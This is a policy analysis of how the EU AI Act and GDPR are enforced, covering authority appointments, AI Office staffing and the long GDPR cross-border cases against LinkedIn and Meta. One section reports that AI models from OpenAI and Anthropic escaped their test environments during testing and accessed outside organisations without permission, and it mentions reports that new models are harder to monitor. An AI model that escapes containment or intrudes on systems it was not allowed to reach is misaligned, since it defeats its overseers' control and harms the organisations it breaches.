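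The directive would do little for the women in the hiring case. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Under its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough for a claim by themselves. A rejected applicant would have to rely mainly on discrimination law, usually against the employer. The employer might then try to recover its costs from the Portuguese firm, and the firm from the US company, but their contracts could limit or exclude those claims.

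If the same model is instead built into a medical device and an error injures a patient, the patient could sue both the device maker and the US company. Burnat and Davidson find that this kind of liability can make a vendor do more to prevent harm even when a fault is hard to detect, because liability depends on the harm itself. Claims are harder to win in practice than that result suggests, since claimants generally have to show a defect and a causal link. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some technically complex cases. Even a successful claim would only require the US company to pay damages, not to repair the model, although repeated claims would give it a strong reason to do so.

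## Staffing, readiness and the first cases since August 2026

The hiring case assumes that Portugal has an authority ready to take the applicant's complaint. In September 2025, Portugal's Secretary of State for Digitalisation announced that the National Communications Authority would be that authority. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks these appointments, still listed Portugal among the countries that had only partly settled theirs.

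### How many countries have appointed authorities

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that test and certify some high-risk systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of public documents, found that a week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. It attributes the delays to disputes over which body should get which powers (as in France), slow legislatures (Luxembourg) and elections (Germany).

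The newest EU-wide count is the Future of Life Institute's, dated 17 June 2026. Nine countries had appointed both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two appointments. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had appointed neither.

Germany has probably become the tenth country since then. Its implementing law took effect on 29 July and made the Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority and central complaints body, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. The draft also made it the notifying authority. Poland may have followed, because its lower house passed a bill on 11 June.

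The European Commission's list of single points of contact gives a lower figure. By March 2026 it named contact points for eight countries, three of which still awaited final adoption at national level. The list includes Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, which had not completed their appointments by June according to the later count, and omits Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which had.

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much higher figure and reports that every member state complied with the duty to notify its authorities. The total includes existing product-safety bodies, such as the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. These bodies may well have to deal with AI inside the products they already check, but CV-ranking software is not one of those products, so the total does not show that anyone is responsible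 for it.

A country may appoint its authorities and still give people no way to complain. Denmark's law appointing its authorities took effect in August 2025, but a year later B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the country had not appointed a national supervisor and had no complaint route. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law covers only some of the Act's rules, but that is a guess.

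EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August 2026. Because of these delays, nobody could enforce the transparency rules against an ordinary company's chatbot in a country without an authority.

Missing authorities would also weaken the cross-border procedures. In Germany, the single point of contact is the AI Office's only counterpart, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*. A referral under Article 75(2a) has to go through the single point of contact, so a country without one has no proper route for a referral. A country without an authority also could not restrict the hiring tool if Portugal withdrew it and no one objected.

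The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a member state that has missed the deadline. The delay to the high-risk rules makes this less urgent, because national authorities will not have to deal with a case like the Portuguese one until December 2027.

### One authority or many

The Act lets each country decide how many authorities to have, and the results differ widely. The table shows eight arrangements from the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 survey.

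| Country | Who supervises AI systems | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications | Appointed |
| Hungary | The Minister for Enterprise Development | Appointed |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency | Appointed |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Appointed; central AI office planned |
| Netherlands | Ten sector authorities, two of them coordinating | Draft law |
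| Latvia | 12 to 14 bodies | Recommended in a ministry's report |
| Poland | A new commission for AI | Bill passed by the lower house |
| Spain | An AI agency created in 2023, with sector authorities | Agency exists; draft law pending |

The simple entries hide some complexity. CMS points out that Italy's law also gives roles to the central bank and two other financial regulators.

A single authority is easier for complainants to find and can compare cases from different sectors, which would help when several kinds of product use the same faulty model. Sector authorities know the products better, but dividing cases among them could scatter the evidence of a shared model fault, even within one country. Much depends on whether the coordinating body collects case details or only forwards letters.

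According to CMS, Spain's draft law would make the AI agency responsible for supervising the high-risk uses in points 1 to 5 of Annex III. Hiring is in point 4, so the Spanish applicants in the hiring case would have an obvious place to complain if the final law keeps that division.

The Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but Hungary chose a minister for enterprise development, whose job also includes helping companies grow. Critics raised a similar concern about the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

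### What is known about national staff and budgets

Very little information about the authorities' staffing and readiness is public. Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources, and to report on those resources to the Commission every two years. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, wrote to member states with guidance on that report and asked them to list each authority's powers. Neither the Commission's list of contact points nor the Future of Life Institute's survey gives staff numbers or budgets, so it isn't possible to say which countries could investigate a language model today.

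The Commission estimated that member states would need 117 staff to supervise same-provider systems, an average of just over four per country. The estimate did not cover third-party systems, which member states still have to supervise and which are probably far more numerous.

CMS doubts that most national authorities could understand an AI system's source code even if they obtained it, because the code may be enormous and may change continuously. This is less of a problem for the Portuguese tool, because testing it with matched CVs requires some statistical skill but no reading of code. The Portuguese authority would need much more expertise to judge whatever the AI Office sent it about the model.

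### The AI Office's 36 evaluators

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began. This figure covers only one unit, although some later accounts treat it as the EU's entire enforcement staff. The *New York Times* reported about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit in September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The two numbers probably describe the same group at slightly different times.

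The AI Office is now also responsible for AI systems. The Commission estimated that this task would require 53 full-time staff, more than the whole evaluation unit has. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The office may therefore also have to supervise small outside companies that offer their AI systems inside ChatGPT.

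Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech site expects enforcement to be selective until then and to follow complaints rather than routine checks. That seems likely, and it would give the lowest priority to model faults that nobody complains about, such as a small drop in women's scores across many hiring tools.

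Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, also criticised enforcement, saying it was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a letter to EU leaders in which the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those claims itself, for example on computing power and test results.

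The Commission has responded mainly by pointing to what it has done. On 31 July it presented a new team to police AI companies (*EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect*, 2026), and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and was ready to take all necessary steps. None of this addresses the request for 160 staff, and it is unclear whether the Commission added people for the new team or gave existing staff a new title.

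### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he had a close view of the requests but is not neutral. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says the requests show that it now expects companies to be prepared.

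Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the first requests to 1 September. That can't be right, because Euractiv's report appeared six days earlier, but the Commission may have sent another batch on 1 September.

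The requests had two parts. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect models from theft, by people or by AI
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler.

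Not every provider received a request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

Nothing in the published descriptions of these questions concerns discrimination or errors in other companies' products, because model providers' duties are narrow. The AI Office's files may therefore contain little that would help a national authority investigate a hiring tool.

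### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both sets of incidents were public by 31 July, when senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

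The Commission first relied on documents that the two companies gave it voluntarily. It found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

These requests are hard to date exactly from press accounts. Virkkunen spoke about the AI Office's requests on 9 October and again on 14 October in Dublin, where she named no company and listed subjects that match those of August. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) had already reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also places the requests to the two companies in October. Most plausibly, the August requests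 covered general safety practices, and a separate set, sent by mid-October, covered the incidents.

In late November, Uuk summarised a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Rapporteur's report may describe a third round of questions or give a fuller account of the October ones.

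| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the incidents |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | First formal requests to model providers |
| By mid-October | Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 24 November | Uuk reports additional questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may open soon |

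Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could open formal investigations in December but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an investigation by 6 December, when Stanciuc wrote about the report. The October headlines that describe the AI Office as "investigating" the companies therefore don't refer to formal investigations.

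### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, and both companies were testing when the incidents happened. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

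The Act's text gives the Commission's position some support. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exclusion covered everything that happens before release. A company could reply that Article 55 applies only once it has put the model on the market, when it must also look back at risks from development. On that reading, a model that the company never releases would stay outside the Act.

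Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3 defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An unplanned escape fits that definition poorly, even though the model reached real companies' computers.

The outcome could therefore depend on the companies' release dates. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. Article 2(8) excludes only activity before release, so it would be a weak defence for that model if OpenAI had already released that version in the EU, and a stronger one for a model still in development.

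Timing is also a difficulty, because the Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, after the companies had disclosed both sets of incidents. The providers have had duties since August 2025, but EU law generally does not allow a penalty that did not apply at the time of the conduct. A fine would probably be easier to defend if the Commission based it on risk assessments that were still inadequate after 2 August, or on misleading answers to its requests.

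If the lawyers are right about the exclusion, there is a gap in competence over the model itself, and no national authority could fill it. Laws against hacking would still apply, but they cover the break-in and don't require a company to improve its testing.

### What the first cases can show about a national complaint

The incidents are a useful test of how quickly the AI Office works under favourable conditions. The companies admitted what had happened, the news was reported worldwide, and the AI Office had exclusive power over both providers. Four months after its powers began, it was still reading replies. This is not necessarily slow for a new regulator with a disputed legal basis, but the hiring case would have none of those favourable conditions.

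These cases also show how hard it can be to get information from a model company. The Commission had to move from documents provided voluntarily to formal requests, and it was still asking where in the EU the incidents had done harm. Experience so far suggests that the AI Office will often miss the 30-day limit for answering a national authority under Article 75(3) when it has to ask the company for information it does not already have.

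Neither case involved another company's product built on the model or an individual's complaint to a national authority. Nobody had to work out whether the model or an application was at fault. The cases therefore provide no evidence on whether the AI Office would respond to a request from an authority in Lisbon about a biased hiring tool.

No referral from a national authority to the AI Office appears to be public. The reports by Euractiv, Mätzler, Uuk and Stanciuc mention none. Member states exchanged experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the AI Board meeting on 18 November, but Uuk's account describes no shared case. Authorities may have made confidential requests, since the Act does not require them to announce a referral.

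Even a complete absence of requests would show little. Authorities cannot use Article 75(3) until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Articles 75(2a) and 88(2) already applied, but in the first four months many authorities were still waiting for a law that would let them open a case.

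## Why cross-border data protection cases have taken years

The GDPR is the nearest precedent for cross-border cases under the AI Act, and its enforcement has involved long delays. Data protection authorities took more than four years to decide some of the first complaints, filed in May 2018.

### The path of a complaint

The GDPR's one-stop-shop gives a company one main regulator, the *lead authority*, for its cross-border use of personal data. Under Article 56, this is the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment, roughly the EU office that makes the decisions about the data. Any other authority whose residents are affected, or that received a complaint, is a *concerned authority*. *Getting Critical* (2022), a legal study of cloud providers, points out that a company with no establishment in the EU cannot use the one-stop-shop and has to deal with each country's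 authority separately.

Most of the major technology companies in Europe, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, are based in Ireland, according to *Priorities for more effective tech regulation* (2023). Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore leads many of the largest cases.

Suppose a woman in Madrid complains to the Spanish authority about a social network whose main EU office is in Dublin. The Spanish authority passes her complaint to the Irish one, which investigates, writes a draft decision and sends it to the concerned authorities under Article 60. They have four weeks to object. If nobody objects, the Irish authority adopts the decision. If it accepts an objection, it sends them a revised draft, and if it rejects one, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute. If her complaint fails, the Spanish authority issues the rejection, so that she can challenge it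 in a Spanish court.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline before the 2025 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the complaint | Authority that received it | None |
| Investigation | Lead authority | None |
| Draft decision | Lead authority | None, only "without delay" |
| Objections to the draft | Concerned authorities | Four weeks |
| Revised draft, if needed | Lead authority | None |
| Objections to the revised draft | Concerned authorities | Two weeks |
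| Final decision, if no objection remains | Lead authority | None |

An authority could take years to write a draft, although the authorities that checked it had weeks. Under Article 78, the woman could go to court if she heard nothing about her complaint for three months, but a letter saying that the investigation was continuing would normally have been enough to rule out a court case on that ground.

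Local cases are an exception. If a complaint concerns only an establishment in Spain or substantially affects only people there, the Spanish authority can handle it itself unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take it over.

### LinkedIn, 2018 to 2024

On 28 May 2018, three days after the GDPR began to apply, the French campaign group La Quadrature du Net filed a complaint against LinkedIn on behalf of 8,540 people. It argued that LinkedIn had no valid legal basis for analysing its members' behaviour and showing them targeted advertising. The French authority, the CNIL, forwarded the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The dates below come from the Commission's final decision, *In the matter of LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company* (2024).

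| Stage | Dates | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint reaches the Irish authority | 28 May to 6 July 2018 | 39 | 2% |
| Irish authority opens an inquiry | 6 July to 20 August 2018 | 45 | 2% |
| Investigation, up to a preliminary draft for LinkedIn | 20 August 2018 to 25 April 2023 | 1,709 | 73% |
| Preliminary draft to formal draft for the other authorities | 25 April 2023 to 11 July 2024 | 443 | 19% |
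| Formal draft to final decision | 11 July to 22 October 2024 | 103 | 4% |
| Total | | 2,339 | 100% |

The case took almost six years and five months, and the other authorities received a formal draft only in the last three and a half months. The Italian, French and Bavarian authorities sent comments, with the last comments sent exactly four weeks after the draft. None of the concerned authorities objected.

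LinkedIn answered the Irish authority's first questions within 42 days. The authority sent its next questions 473 days later. For part of that time, it was checking whether the French group validly represented the complainants. The CNIL supplied details of one complainant in May 2019 and confirmed the group's legal status in December 2019.

The authority took another 254 days after LinkedIn's last set of answers to produce a first version of its "statement of issues", which set out the facts and the questions to decide. It issued the preliminary draft decision 489 days after the final version of that statement. The other authorities received the formal draft 357 days after LinkedIn had commented on the preliminary draft.

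Those four intervals add up to 1,573 days, or two-thirds of the case, and in each of them the authority had to take the next major step. LinkedIn took 222 days to answer three sets of questions and comment on two drafts. That is less than a tenth of the case, so the company's reply times explain little of the delay. The authority was not necessarily idle during the long intervals, since it had to analyse the answers and also exchanged letters with the parties.

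A long investigation also creates extra work. In January 2020, LinkedIn stopped relying on its contract with members as a legal basis for targeted advertising, after the EDPB published guidelines on the subject. The Irish authority then had to assess LinkedIn's practice at two dates.

The Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn a total of €310 million and ordered it to bring its use of the data into line with the law (*Inquiry into LinkedIn Ireland Unlimited Company*).

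### Facebook and Instagram, 2018 to the turn of 2023

The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems and his organisation noyb filed two even older complaints, about Facebook and Instagram, on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply (Irish Examiner, *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m*). They argued that Meta was forcing users to agree to behavioural advertising by requiring them to accept new terms to keep using the services.

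The Irish data protection authority sent the other authorities its draft decision about Facebook on 6 October 2021, according to a General Court text on the legal database Lexploria. That was more than three years and four months after the complaint. Several authorities objected to parts of the draft, and the case went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The final decision came around the start of 2023, about 15 months after the draft.

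The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* lists fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, and a three-month deadline for Meta to comply. Both fines were much higher than in the original drafts.

The last stage took the Irish authority about 15 months in the Facebook case, where other authorities objected, and just over three months in the LinkedIn case, where none did. This comparison suggests that the dispute may have added roughly a year. That is a long time for a complainant, but the investigation and drafting before the last stage took more than three years in the Facebook case and about six in the LinkedIn case.

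These cases are unrepresentative because they all began in the first week of a new law, concerned the business models of very large companies, and had the same lead authority. That authority, the Irish Data Protection Commission, replaced an earlier regulator on 25 May 2018.

### Routine complaints and large inquiries

Most cross-border complaints are much smaller. A typical one might come from a person who asked a company for a copy of her data and got no answer. The company can end that dispute by sending the data, and the authority does not have to decide any new point of law.

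According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, 43% more than in 2024, but four large-scale inquiries. It also notified other authorities of 163 amicable resolutions, in which the company and the complainant had settled the matter. If those 163 are among the 208 complaints, nearly four in five were settled.

The fines are just as lopsided. Of the €530.8 million the Irish authority imposed in 2025, €530 million came from a single penalty against TikTok for transferring European users' data to China.

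EU-wide figures combine small and large cases. According to *Clarity in action*, the European Data Protection Board's annual report for 2025, authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases that year. They started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, of which 572 were final decisions.

The figures do not establish that the system now finishes more cases than it receives. The decisions of 2025 mostly concern cases from earlier years, and a register entry is not the same unit as a decision. Some of the 572 decisions probably only record a settlement. If the register counted all of Ireland's amicable resolutions as final decisions, they would make up 28% of the total. The figures also do not include how long each case took, so a four-month complaint counts as much as the one against LinkedIn would have.

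The same report lists 1,173 procedures to identify the lead and concerned authorities, almost three for every new case in the register, though the count may include matters that never became registered cases. Even so, authorities evidently have to work out regularly which of them is responsible, and before the reform this step had no general deadline either.

### What the critics' figures measure

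noyb publishes its own data on how long its complaints take. An undated page of noyb on the Irish authority gives an average of two years and 11 months for complaints still pending there, and one year and four months for closed ones. The average for closed cases is flattering, because easy complaints close first and the hard ones are missing from it. In 2023, for example, the LinkedIn case would have been five years old and would not have counted towards such an average at all. The pending cases give a truer picture of difficult complaints, although they will take longer still by the time they close.

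noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) found that, across all countries, authorities had not decided 85.9% of the more than 800 cases noyb had filed, and that over 58% of its cases had been waiting for more than 18 months. Only 3.9% had ended with a legal finding. noyb is a campaigning organisation that often picks new or contested legal questions, so its cases are probably slower than average. Some were also domestic, and some were too recent to expect a decision.

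noyb's best-known figure concerns fines. In noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis of EDPB statistics from 2018 to 2023, an average of 1.3% of cases before the authorities ended in a fine. This covers complaints and investigations that authorities opened themselves, domestic ones included. It measures neither speed nor success, since a complainant who finally gets her data may be satisfied without any fine.

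Ireland fined companies in 0.26% of cases, well below the average, but the rate was even lower in France (0.10%) and the Netherlands (0.03%). Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%. Ireland is therefore not the only country that rarely fines companies. A country with a low rate can still impose very large penalties, as Ireland's fines averaged about €476 million a year over the same period.

A 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, found that 98% of the major cross-border GDPR cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved, as quoted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This is a better measure of the problem than the share of fines because it leaves out routine complaints, but it dates from the law's fourth year. The LinkedIn and Facebook cases, both open at the time, have since ended in large fines, so the figure is evidence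 of delay rather than of a refusal to act.

### Differing national procedures

The official explanation for the delays is that each authority follows its own country's administrative law. McMahon, a lawyer at the Irish firm McCann FitzGerald, says the EU needed a reform because procedures varied.

National procedures differ, sometimes in odd ways. According to noyb, authorities in France and Sweden did not treat a complainant as a party to the case, while in Poland a complainant had to travel to Warsaw and photograph the file with a phone. In the Meta cases, the disagreement was over who decides the scope of a case. According to noyb's *Meta Advertising Ban*, the complaint sets the scope under Austrian and German law, whereas the Irish authority believed that Irish law allowed it to narrow the scope.

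A similar clash occurred in the LinkedIn case, where the Irish authority would share its statement of issues with La Quadrature du Net only if the group signed a confidentiality undertaking. The group refused, so it saw neither that document nor the preliminary draft of the decision on its own complaint.

Different procedures can easily cause disputes and leave complainants uninformed. They explain the length of the LinkedIn investigation less convincingly, because apart from the checks on the French group's status, most of that time was spent on work inside one authority, under one country's law.

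### Workload and money

*Priorities for more effective tech regulation* cites the continued lack of resources as an important reason for weak enforcement. The Irish figures for 2025 support this. The Irish authority received 16,160 new cases of all kinds, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, an increase of 12%, so its backlog grew.

noyb disputes the argument. It points out that authorities' budgets rose by up to 130% between 2020 and 2024, and that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% without a significant increase in fines. This shows that money alone does not produce fines. It does not show that the authorities had enough staff, because their workload may have grown faster than their budgets, and because an authority can resolve a complaint without fining anybody.

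For a large inquiry, the kind of staff an authority has probably matters as much as the number. It could hire twenty people to answer routine complaints and still have only a few lawyers able to write a decision like the one on LinkedIn, which runs to about 140 pages before its appendices.

### Litigation by companies

Large companies challenge sanctions in court. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) suggests that some authorities may have hesitated to impose sanctions because they expected long and expensive lawsuits.

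The lawsuits take years. The EDPB was a party to 15 cases before the EU's courts in 2025, most of them attempts to annul its binding decisions. Meta's challenges over Facebook and Instagram, which date from 2023, were still listed as pending in the Board's report for 2025. WhatsApp challenged a Board decision of July 2021, and the courts did not settle whether it was allowed to sue until February 2026.

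The Irish Data Protection Commission's main defence of how long its cases take is that it has to be fair to the company under investigation. In its LinkedIn decision, the authority said it had told LinkedIn what it was investigating, given it enough time to answer (with extensions where necessary), and let it comment on the preliminary draft and on later changes. LinkedIn still complained that the procedure was unfair. If the authority had skipped one of those steps, LinkedIn would have had a good argument for annulling the €310 million fine.

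The defence is partly right. Companies have a right to be heard, and a fast decision that a court later annuls helps nobody. But most lawsuits come after the decision, so they delay its effects rather than the decision. Fear of litigation could explain why an authority drafts slowly and carefully. The hearings account for only a small part of the LinkedIn timeline.

### The lead authority's incentives

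Critics of the one-stop-shop argue that it rewards countries for being slow. A country that earns jobs and taxes from technology companies' European headquarters has little reason to pay for a strict regulator, and weak enforcement mostly harms people elsewhere. *Priorities for more effective tech regulation* describes the result as a race to the bottom between member states. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* reports that some commentators refer to an "Ireland loophole", and that critics sometimes accuse the Irish authority of preferring a light touch.

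noyb's evidence for this is mainly its own experience. It says that Schrems had to bring three sets of litigation against the Irish authority before Meta received a €1.2 billion fine in 2023, that the matter took more than ten years, and that the legal costs came to an estimated €10 million or more. About half of that time was before the GDPR applied, so it says as much about the old law as about the one-stop-shop.

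The Irish authority can answer that it has issued €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of leaving technology companies alone. noyb replies that other authorities, acting through the EDPB, made it impose the largest fines. That is consistent with the Facebook and Instagram cases, where the Irish drafts proposed much lower fines, but not with the LinkedIn case, where no authority objected to the draft.

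On the available evidence, the incentives argument explains the disputes over the size of fines better than it explains the delays. The dates in the LinkedIn case show that most of the delay occurred within the lead authority, which counts against differing procedures and slow replies as the main cause. They don't show whether the authority had too few staff or too little urgency, because either would produce the same long gaps between documents. In both cases the lack of deadlines mattered, because other authorities had no timetable to hold the Irish authority to and could not simply take over the investigation.

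### The 2025 procedural regulation

The EU responded with Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, a separate law that keeps the one-stop-shop and adds a timetable. It was published in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules*) and applies from 2 April 2027 (law firm Arthur Cox, 2025). The table compares its main time limits with the LinkedIn case. The limits come from the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025).

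| Step | New limit | LinkedIn case |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the presumed lead authority | 6 weeks | 39 days |
| Lead authority confirms that it is competent | 6 weeks | 45 days until it opened the inquiry |
| Summary of key issues for the other authorities | 3 months after confirmation | No equivalent; LinkedIn got a first statement of issues after almost 3 years |
| Company's reply to the preliminary findings | 3 to 6 weeks | 86 days |
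| Draft decision | 15 months after confirmation, or up to 27 with an extension | Almost 71 months after the inquiry opened |
| Final decision, if nobody objects | 1 month after the period for objections | 75 days |

If everyone used all the time allowed and nobody objected, a complaint would take about 20 months, or 32 with the extension. The LinkedIn complaint took 77 months. Even the Facebook draft, which came much sooner, would have missed the extended deadline by almost 11 months.

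The *summary of key issues* gives other authorities a formal say early in a case, whereas they used to get one only at the end. In it, the lead authority must set out the main facts, the rules the company may have broken and, where possible, the measures it is considering. The other authorities have four weeks to comment, and the lead authority must respond. If they can't agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the EDPB decides, so a disagreement like the one over the Meta complaints should come up in the first year instead of the fourth. Once the scope is settled, authorities can reopen it only in limited circumstances.

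The lead authority must also keep an electronic *cooperation file* for each case, which the other authorities can open remotely. It must add information such as the company's replies and its own legal analysis within a week of that information becoming available. An authority in Madrid, for example, could then see if nothing had happened in a case for a year.

Some smaller rules address problems from the LinkedIn case. If the authority that receives a complaint finds it admissible, the lead authority must accept that finding, so it could no longer spend months checking a French group's papers with the CNIL. Complainants get a non-confidential version of the preliminary findings through their own country's authority.

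Straightforward cases have shorter procedures. Authorities can close a complaint about a person's own rights, such as access to her data, once they have evidence that the company has fixed the problem and the complainant has not objected within four weeks. For other straightforward cases, authorities can use a simplified procedure, with a 12-month deadline for a draft decision. This procedure is not normally available for cases affecting large numbers of people in several countries.

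### Whether the deadlines will hold

Under Article 14 of the new regulation, a step that an authority takes after the deadline is still valid. This sensibly prevents a company from escaping a fine merely because its regulator was slow, but it also means that an authority faces no automatic consequence for missing a deadline.

The lead authority also decides whether to extend its own deadline. It must have an exceptional reason based on the complexity of the case and take account of other authorities' objections, but those authorities can't veto the extension. Almost any investigation of a global company's business model could qualify as complex. The 15 months also stop running while the EDPB settles a dispute over scope.

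Two things put pressure on the lead authority to act on time. If it misses the extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act can take provisional measures in its own country. A complainant can also sue for inaction, and the court must then consider whether the authority kept to the time limits. The woman in Madrid would have to sue the Irish authority in Ireland, which few people would do over a social media account.

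*A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, accepts some improvements but warns that the final text may entrench old problems and create new ones. One plausible new problem is workload. The summary, the comments on it, the replies to those comments and the preliminary findings are all extra documents with their own deadlines, and the regulation itself provides no additional investigators. If a staff shortage caused the long intervals in the LinkedIn case, the same shortage could now cause a series of missed deadlines.

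The reform seems most likely to work where authorities disagreed late or didn't know what the lead authority was doing. Its effect on slow investigations is harder to predict, but it should become easier to measure because the EDPB will have to publish the average duration of concluded cases each year.

The new investigation deadlines cover only complaints filed, and investigations opened, after the regulation starts to apply, so older complaints will continue without them. It could take up to 12 weeks for a complaint filed in April 2027 to reach a confirmed lead authority. The first 15-month deadlines for such cases will therefore fall around September 2028, and the first extended deadlines a year later.

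## Disputes between data protection authorities over who decides

When the authorities in a cross-border case disagree, they can take the matter to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in two ways. They normally use Article 65 of the GDPR, which covers disputes over a lead authority's draft decision. In an emergency, Article 66 lets an authority impose a temporary measure in its own country before going to the EDPB. Under either article, the EDPB's decision binds the authorities rather than the company, so the lead authority has to turn it into a decision against the company.

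### Two routes to the EDPB

Under Article 65, the EDPB considers the merits of an objection to a draft decision only if the objection is "relevant and reasoned". It must concern whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the planned measure complies with it, and it must show that the draft poses significant risks, for example to people's rights. An objection does not meet this test if the authority would merely have written the decision differently.

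The EDPB's members are the national authorities, so the lead authority's peers settle the dispute. Under the AI Act, the Commission settles objections to a national measure.

| | Article 65 | Article 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The lead authority, after rejecting an objection | An authority that sees an urgent need to protect people in its country |
| What happens in the meantime | The lead authority cannot adopt its decision | A temporary measure can apply in that country for up to three months |
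| EDPB's deadline, once the file is complete | One month, which the chair can extend by another; then two more weeks if there is still no decision | Two weeks |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds, or a simple majority in the last two weeks | Simple majority |

The EDPB can also use Article 65 to settle which authority is the lead. But authorities cannot object to a draft that the lead authority has not written, so the procedure is of little use in a stalled investigation.

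### WhatsApp, 2021

In December 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. According to the Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2022), the inquiry covered both users and non-users, and included the data WhatsApp shared with other Facebook companies.

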